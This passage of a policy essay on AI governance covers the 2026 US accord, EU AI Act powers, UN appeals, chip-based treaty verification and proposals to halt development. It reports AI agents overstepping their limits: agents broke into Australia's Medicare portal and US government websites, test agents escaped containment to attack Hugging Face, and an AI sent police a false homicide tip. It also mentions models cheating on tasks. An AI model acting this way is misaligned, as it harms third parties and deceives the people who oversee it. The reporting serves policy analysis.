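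The accord does cover training, which the June order leaves out. It also makes outside assessment a norm for companies that had been slower to accept it, though some signatories were already taking some of these steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord might also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken public promise, such as a privacy policy that a company ignores, as a deceptive practice. The commission could in principle do the same here, but the accord is so vague that a company would rarely be in clear breach.

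Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but the group's powers and membership remained undefined. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

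### Reporting becomes "not optional"

The voluntary approach came under strain within weeks. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had used government websites improperly. The White House responded that companies had to report such incidents and repair any damage. The administration's Super Intelligence Force warned that doing so was "not optional", VandeHei and Allen report.

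There was good reason to demand faster reports. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. OpenAI learned only from outside researchers that other agents of its own had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A reporting duty would have helped with the Australian delay but not with the American cases, because OpenAI hadn't noticed those itself.

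Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to file such reports. California has passed one, but its narrow definition of an incident would probably not cover a false police tip. The White House demand is broader, but no statute sets its deadline or penalty.

Officials could put pressure on companies through criminal law. Under the June order, the attorney general is to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and Trump said in September that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle regulatory matters. However, the main anti-hacking statute applies to intentional intrusion, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company intended what its AI agents did without instructions. The threat of an investigation might still persuade a company to report such intrusions, particularly if it also needs officials' goodwill for its next release.

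### Why the administration refuses a slowdown

Trump has intervened in individual releases but rejects general limits. On the day of the accord he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he thinks will be bigger than the industrial revolution. He expects it to bring "unbelievable growth". Rugaber and colleagues report that investment in data centres has already sped up economic growth and raised stock prices. Trump also describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents, but he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

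The argument about competition with China has some force. A limit on American companies alone would not slow Chinese ones, and a government that believes the winner takes everything will not want to give up any of its lead. But Trump also says that the United States is "leading by a lot", which weakens the claim that any slowdown would be ruinous. A country with a large lead can delay by two or three months with less risk than one that is barely ahead, and estimates put the delay from a 60-day waiting period at about that length.

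The administration's own actions had similar drawbacks. Stratfor warned in June that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell theirs. The export-control letter kept two of the country's best models off the market for 19 days. Under California's SB 27, a developer could sell a new model during the waiting period before using it for research. Officials who want to protect American sales have some reason to prefer that rule to a sudden ban.

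### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of government work.

Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation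 Upheld*, 2026). Both decisions can stand because they concern different statutes, but together they leave other developers unsure how far companies can set conditions on military use.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander could reasonably worry that a supplier able to alter or halt a model might do so in the middle of an operation. But the same ability is essential for safety, because someone must be able to halt a model that misbehaves. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how the army fights, but the Pentagon could have bought from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms. The designation went further and penalised Anthropic for proposing those terms.

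A presidential memorandum of June 5 requires that any AI systems national security agencies adopt be reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also directs the agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Together with the accord, the memorandum divides responsibility unevenly, because the government wants the final word on how it uses the models but leaves the companies responsible for making them safe.

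### A licensing system in practice?

Conner concluded in October that the administration had created a licensing system in practice, though not in law. The Center for American Progress likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that resisted. The administration denies this. A White House official told CNBC that it doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases, and the June order expressly disclaims any licence requirement.

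A licensing system normally defines what it covers, requires companies to apply, issues official decisions and penalises anyone who goes ahead without approval. The framework defines what it covers, but the definition is secret. The law doesn't require companies to apply, but executives told The Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards. Officials also decide, at least, who gets a model first. As for penalties, the government has shown once that it can take a model off the market.

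Conner's reading describes fairly well how OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google have to behave when they release a model that is strong at hacking. It doesn't cover training or most internal use, and the system may barely affect Meta, SpaceX or anyone who publishes open weights. The evidence of compulsion also comes mainly from a few weeks in June. If a company released a covered model without a review and nothing happened, the official denial of compulsion would be much more convincing.

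Calling the framework voluntary also helps protect it from a lawsuit, whether or not companies feel free to refuse. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped it.

Licensing would raise constitutional questions even with a statute. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad. Graduate student Daniel Bernstein sued, and a federal court held that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, though the full court later withdrew that ruling and the government relaxed its rules. Nobody yet knows whether judges would treat a model's weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include free-speech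 protections either way.

### Informal power and a statute

Informal power let Commerce take two models off the market in one evening, while Congress would need months or years to pass Amodei's proposed veto. But once a statute exists, it can also allow fast decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days of the request and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. Under similar rules, Anthropic would have known within about a week whether an independent body believed the government's account of the flaw in Fable 5. Instead, it waited 19 days, and no independent body ruled on that account.

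The biggest weakness of informal power is that it is unpredictable. The planned review shrank from 90 days to 30 in less than two weeks, and the threshold for it is secret. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that the industry had bet on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some people in it now missed the kind of regulation it had expected from President Biden. Uncertainty might make companies more cautious, since they can't design a model to barely pass an unknown test. It can also make them less open. If Sacks is right that the June ban began with a partner's report of a security flaw, developers now have a reason to let fewer outsiders look for flaws.

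A company can appeal only if the government has made a formal decision. The Pentagon's formal designations led to two reasoned judgments, even if they conflict. OpenAI could have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6, but it couldn't ask a judge to review that request. The public has even less recourse. If officials allow the release of a dangerous model after a confidential review, the public may never learn that they saw the problem. A statute could require officials to publish their reasons, with sensitive details removed.

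Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process for doing so. Until it does, officials who discover a dangerous model have only their existing powers, and a flawed export order may be better than none. But the lack of a law doesn't justify the secrecy or the choice of a single target. The administration could publish the framework's procedures and apply the same test to every company's models without waiting for Congress.

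## Other governments and agreements between states

Even if Congress gave officials a veto over training, the veto would cover only developers under US jurisdiction. A government can normally regulate what happens on its territory, what its own companies do and what anyone sells to its residents. Only the power over sales gives it influence over a foreign developer. Brazil could keep a model off the Brazilian market, but it couldn't stop a company in California from training the model or using it to build a successor. The United States likewise has no authority over a training run in Hangzhou. Other governments have so far used the size of their markets as leverage, tried to agree on principles, or appealed to the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

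### The EU's power over foreign developers

The European Commission explains that the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Until then, its officials depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

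Its main powers come from the Act, including *Article 93*, and from the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Condition or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Demand information and interview staff | Must protect business secrets |
| Evaluate a model | Get access to weights, source code and internal systems, up to everything employees can see | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
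| Take interim measures | Keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach |
| Request measures | Ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | May accept binding commitments instead |
| Fine | Take up to 3% of yearly sales | The company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

These access rights go further than those Anthropic has granted METR. The Commission can make a developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the company can't study their questions and train the model to answer them well. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, which would count heavily against Accenture.

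Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The text of Article 93 contradicts him. It only lets the Commission "request" a restriction, but the Act lets the Commission fine a company that ignores a request, and the July rules let it order interim measures. A company ordered to restrict a model under those rules would probably argue in court that procedural rules can't turn a request into an order. Scannell also said, more convincingly, that a ban may not matter much if people can still get the model online.

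Withdrawal from the EU market is potentially a much bigger threat than a fine. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $100 billion a year, including $20 billion in the EU. The largest possible fine is $3 billion, while losing the EU market would cost $20 billion in sales every year. The developer could still leave Europe and continue its work if it expected to earn more than that by reaching the next generation of models first.

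The AI Office is also small for the job. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and that the Commission had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

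The summer's incidents gave the Commission its first cases. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, Foo (2026) reported. Australia did not get such advance notice. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

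The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is that the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, in the text reproduced by ETO AGORA. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models in a test. On a literal reading, the Act did not apply to OpenAI's test, even though the agents got out of the test environment.

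There are several ways around this reading. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which might include the activity on Hugging Face's servers, although OpenAI never planned to test anything there. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from development as well as use. Stanciuc's article mentions a similar route, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

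Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, finds the Commission's case-by-case approach too uncertain. He wants the Commission to publish its interpretation, and he would change the law if the exemption turned out to be as broad as some lawyers think. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that an agent loose in the real world can't be in a "regulatory black hole".

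The answer also matters for recursive self-improvement. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the Act as exempting pre-training and post-training but covering a model once the company uses it internally. On that view, a developer could train a model without European oversight but would come under the Act when the model started writing code for its successor. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company might claim that a model which only does AI research qualifies. The Act's preamble weakens that claim because it treats product-oriented research separately, but no court has decided the point. A company could keep the question open for years by contesting a fine.

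### The appeal to the Security Council

On September 23, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. Amodei asked states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. He and Altman also asked states to keep the power of AI from ending up with one company or country. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) carries the Associated Press account of the replies.

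| Who answered | Position |
|---|---|
| Britain | The developers are right, and the G20 should agree on one set of global standards |
| France | States must regulate AI internationally, as they did atomic energy |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure; allies should share in the benefits |
| China | Every country should choose its own technology, and states should promote open-source models |
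| Liberia | Hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later |

Earlier that week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

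The Council had heard a similar appeal in July 2023, at its first meeting on AI, when Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that companies couldn't be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). China warned at the same meeting that AI must not become a "runaway horse" (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). By 2026, the main change was that developers' warnings had become more urgent. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution, so the Council can limit frontier development only if both want it to.

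Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, therefore addressed his demands to individual countries. He wants each country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country can do this without UN approval, but an excluded company can continue its research at home, as it can under the EU's powers.

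### China's own rules and the incident channel

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, didn't take up the idea of pacing. He warned against technology blocs that force other countries to choose sides, and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". Self-interest plainly plays a part, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. But the US government gave his argument some support in June, when its export-control letter cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models within hours. Nobody can cut off a country's access to an open model that it runs on its own computers, which also makes open models hard to reconcile with pacing.

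China has controlled the release of AI services at home for longer than any Western government has. Its 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This resembles the veto on release that Amodei wanted in June, except that the assessment deals largely with what a model may say, including about politics. The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they leave out internal use, where self-improvement would happen.

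The Chinese government can also direct companies without a published rule. In 2025, the country's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. With that much informal influence, the government could probably slow its AI developers faster than Washington could. A safety framework published under the regulator's guidance in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks, which is some sign that officials take the danger seriously. But they may still be unwilling to accept a limit that rivals might not observe.

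AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit when the Council met. That week the two countries agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. Such a channel is for dealing with things that have already gone wrong. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. The channel does not slow training runs in either country. It also depends on someone noticing the incident, and OpenAI did not notice when its agents visited US government websites.

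Still, modest communication channels have sometimes come before limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972. On the forecasts current in late 2026, governments might not have nine years to make similar progress on AI.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to bring both countries into an agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 he named the intended result the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

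1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The country's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. The institute's advice shows that the first guardrail would be hard to meet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there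 is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

The compact would give governments a right to be informed and independent experts a right to examine. It contains no veto and no limit on the pace of development. That makes it easier to sign, but the G20 works by consensus, and the United States has already refused a new global structure. Britain may have to choose between a text mild enough for the United States to accept and a stronger one without the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

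Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this order, because although Google DeepMind is based in London, its American parent company could move training elsewhere if Britain alone imposed strict limits. It would have much less reason to move if several countries shared the same rules.

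The case is weaker for inspection and reporting. A company is unlikely to relocate because it must report incidents or let the AI Security Institute test a model. At present, Burnham can only ask companies to cooperate. A law could prevent refusals such as Anthropic's decision not to show a parliamentary committee chair the redacted parts of METR's assessment. Waiting is also risky, because a compact agreed late in 2027 would arrive after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers, and each country would then have to turn the principles into law.

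### States without a frontier developer

Most countries have no AI company that a veto could restrain, but their hospitals, banks and ministries are still exposed, as Australia learned from the Medicare break-in. Görgen reports that days after OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the break-in, it left the case off a list of incidents published alongside its own reporting protocol. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private standards body that would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents. Görgen, who writes about governments of the Global South, objects that the rest of the world is absent from the meetings where a few companies and the US government settle such questions.

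Some states without a frontier developer still have influence over advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could make a verified agreement much easier or much harder to reach. Liberia has nothing comparable, and its market is too small to give it leverage over developers.

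Countries can increase their influence by acting together. Suppose a safety requirement would delay a model by three months and cost its developer $10 billion. A country where the developer earns $1 billion a year couldn't make compliance worthwhile by threatening to exclude it. If 22 such countries, the number that joined the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, made the same threat, the developer would risk losing $22 billion a year. But the threat would have to be credible, and each government would be tempted to withdraw from it so that its own businesses could keep access to the model.

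Britain's offer of its institute's expertise would help such countries judge a model for themselves, but it would not give them a vote on whether the model should exist. Only an agreement binding the states that have developers, or a seat in something like the multinational laboratory discussed above, would give them that vote.

### Agreements verified through chips and data centres

An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on trust, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Software is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which come from very few factories and need a lot of electricity. A hundred thousand of these chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, draw 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 average American homes use.

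*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes monitoring chip shipments, keeping inventories, and updating the chips' built-in software to reveal their location. The aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but treaty inspectors would need the same information. Inspectors could first compare the total sales reported by chipmakers with the chips each country declared. They could then use satellite images and power records to help find undeclared data centres. Finally, they could check what a random sample of chips at the declared sites had been doing, using logs and hashes of the model weights.

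If a share f of the declared chips is doing forbidden work, and inspectors check n chips at random with a reliable test, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of declared chips doing forbidden work | 300 chips checked | 3,000 chips checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |

A large training run at a declared site would therefore be hard to hide, even if inspectors checked only a small fraction of the chips.

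The main objection is that a government that cheated would use chips inspectors don't know about. Sampling declared chips can't detect those, and companies bought many chips before anyone tracked them. Better software also keeps reducing the number of chips a given ability requires, so a hidden stock that is harmless today might be dangerous in two years. Each government would also worry that the other's inspectors had come to steal its model weights.

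Supporters can reply that verification needn't be perfect to change what states do. In most versions of Katzke and Futerman's calculation, a state only has to be confident enough that the other side is holding back, and inspections that catch most large violations could plausibly give it that confidence. Inspectors from neutral countries and hash-based checks would reduce the risk of theft. The hidden-chip problem is harder to answer. It grows with every untracked sale, which is a reason to start counting chips before there is a treaty. An agreement could limit the pace of development, as most proposals of 2026 would, or halt it, as critics of pacing prefer. Under a halt, inspectors would need to detect smaller violations and keep doing so for longer.

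### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will hold back voluntarily but think threats could restrain them. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state to see a rival's superintelligence project as a danger to its survival, whether or not the rival could control the system. The state could first use covert cyberattacks to spoil the rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no leading state would dare to bid openly for dominance, since each can foresee this response.

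"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because a data centre is much easier to damage than to protect. To keep the arrangement stable, it recommends that states tell one another which steps would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

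The nuclear comparison fails because a rival's AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack doesn't have to strike first, but MAIM requires a state to attack before its rival finishes, based on a judgement about software. Gradual self-improvement inside a company might never offer a clear moment to act, while an ordinary training run might look like a bid for dominance. Suppose an intelligence service reviews a rival's progress every month, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that superintelligence is imminent. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21% (1 − 0.99^24). If two rivals watch each other, it rises to 38%, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

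Hendrycks and colleagues answer in their recommendations that clear warnings and open data centres would make false alarms rarer, and that a state could respond to a doubtful case with a cyberattack that delays the rival's training by some weeks, rather than with missiles. They would add that states will consider sabotage even without a written doctrine, so it is better to agree on the rules in advance. This is a fair reason to prepare for the threat, but a much weaker reason to rely on it. To judge when a rival has gone too far, each state would need to know how many chips the other has and how they are being used, which is most of what inspectors would need to verify a treaty. Two governments willing to share that information could use it to agree on a limit before either had a reason to attack.

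## The argument for stopping development instead

Some critics of pacing want governments to agree to halt AI development. They believe a government that only shares decisions about each new model has already accepted that someone will build superintelligence. Inspectors who could verify a limit on development could also help to verify a halt.

The case for stopping development has three premises: nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, learning how will take many years, perhaps decades, and a body with the power to approve models will approve them under pressure, even when the evidence is poor. If all three are true, a government veto adds a second opinion from officials who know no more about making superintelligence safe than the developer does.

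The danger also builds up, because officials would have to be right about every new generation of models. Suppose one generation in ten could escape human control for good, and that a company and an agency together miss 4% of dangerous models if their mistakes are independent and 20% if they always coincide. Each new generation then carries a risk of 0.4% or 2%. Over ten generations, the total risk is

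1 − 0.996^10 ≈ 4% in the first case, and 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% in the second

Advocates of a halt expect something closer to the second case, or worse, because the company and the agency would depend on the same immature tests. They fear an accident that, unlike those in other industries, nobody could learn from.

### Who relies on which premise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, relies mostly on the first premise. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators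 of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks. It also argues that developers are unprepared, because users can still talk models out of their safeguards and models still cheat on tasks. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but they don't show that better methods are decades away.

The AI Futures Project relies more on the second premise. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. He thinks they need many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. MIRI's draft treaty is one of the deals he suggests.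 He would have the United States resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

Within the project, Westover also uses the third premise when he argues that auditors would have to judge safety cases by intuition. But Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, even though he thinks the weakness of officials is a reason not to depend on a veto.

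Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute does not fully rely on any of the three premises. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what its operators wanted. A few companies could still absorb much of the economy, and rival states could still go to war over a decisive advantage. He would ban AI that is highly autonomous, general and smarter than people all at once, but allow "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties or has them only to a controllable degree. For example, he would allow a program that designs proteins better than any chemist if it could do little else. His plan depends on competent regulators because it includes caps on computing power, strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, and safety guarantees that developers must provide before building the riskier permitted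 systems.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Sanders justifies the bill by saying that the companies' own leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology, Common Dreams reports. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would therefore lead to a government veto over deployment, a kind of power that other advocates of a halt distrust.

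The bill's definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, it covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people who use the word mean something far more capable, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet this definition. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

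### What the draft treaty would forbid

MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for a halt. It caps the number of computing operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what the model will be able to do.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
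| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban's size threshold is one hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

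A limit on training operations alone would soon fail. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, improve AI chips, or let developers spread a large training run across many small sites.

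The draft also dates from 2025, when models did little AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate that research, a halt would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. Claude already leads a sizeable share of Anthropic's research, so a halt would probably need such controls now. Inspectors would have to tell whether a model was answering customers or designing its successor, which is much harder than spotting a training run. This is a good reason to act early, but it also means the 2025 text may no longer be enough.

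### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips to declared sites. The rule would cover every group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site and monitor them there with cameras and power measurements. They could also require slow connections between the chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one.

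Large data centres are easy to find, but the 16-chip limit is ambitious. The table shows Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find a hidden site, alongside the time needed to train a model there if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

| H100 chips at the site | Can governments find it? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
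| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Inspectors could easily miss a site that broke the 10^24 limit in under two weeks. But the same site would need about three years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the treaty could still prevent most training on the scale that SB 53 covers. This depends on the research ban, because if methods kept improving threefold a year, then after two years the hidden site would need a run of only about four months to match the ability of today's 10^26 run.

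### Enforcement and the end of the halt

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an executive council, and each would have a veto. Other countries could join the treaty, but they could join the council only if the United States and China both agreed. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

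However, the council has to agree unanimously, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in America. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it. MIRI's draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. That may be realistic, since neither power is likely to accept inspections it can't refuse, but it leaves the treaty weakest in the two countries that would be most suspected of breaking it.

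If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, even one that had never signed, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. The two powers would review each strike only afterwards. False alarms are a danger here, as they are with deterrence by sabotage, though inspections and a duty to answer questions within five days should make them rarer.

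The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a track record of several years, experts agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Because the council decides unanimously, either power could extend the halt indefinitely. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

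Before ending a halt, officials would still have to decide whether the evidence of safety was good enough, and people who wanted the benefits of AI would press them to decide that it was. The third premise therefore applies to the end of a halt as well. If the treaty had held, though, the officials would have years of further research to consult and no rival about to overtake them. Today's models give researchers much more to work with than those of 2023 did, but a halt might still slow safety research by keeping them from studying how more capable models fail.

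### Is a halt infeasible?

Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He is right that a halt is politically infeasible for now. Trump refuses even modest limits on the pace of development, China hasn't taken up the idea of pacing, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist. But Amodei's own plan eventually requires the United States and China to coordinate on safety. A halt would be harder to negotiate and maintain than any limits they agreed on, but both would need much the same checks on chips and data centres. If the two governments can't agree on verification, the coordination in his plan is infeasible too.

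He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If so, a three-month pause during negotiations would use up half the lead, and China might gain by prolonging the talks. The United States could reduce that risk by announcing in advance when it would resume development. The delay from a short pause would also not be very different from the delay under Amodei's proposal, since the AI Futures Project's model predicts that his 60–90 day waiting period would set back full automation of AI research by about two months.

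How much the lead matters depends on whether the leading country could control the AI it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one, and neither country would gain anything by finishing first. If Amodei is right that careful developers can build superintelligence safely, a pause that let a less careful state catch up could increase the danger. Amodei thinks developers and governments can make the risk "very small" with the right choices. Lifland mainly objects that Amodei seems to think they can do this with little international coordination.

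### The benefits forgone

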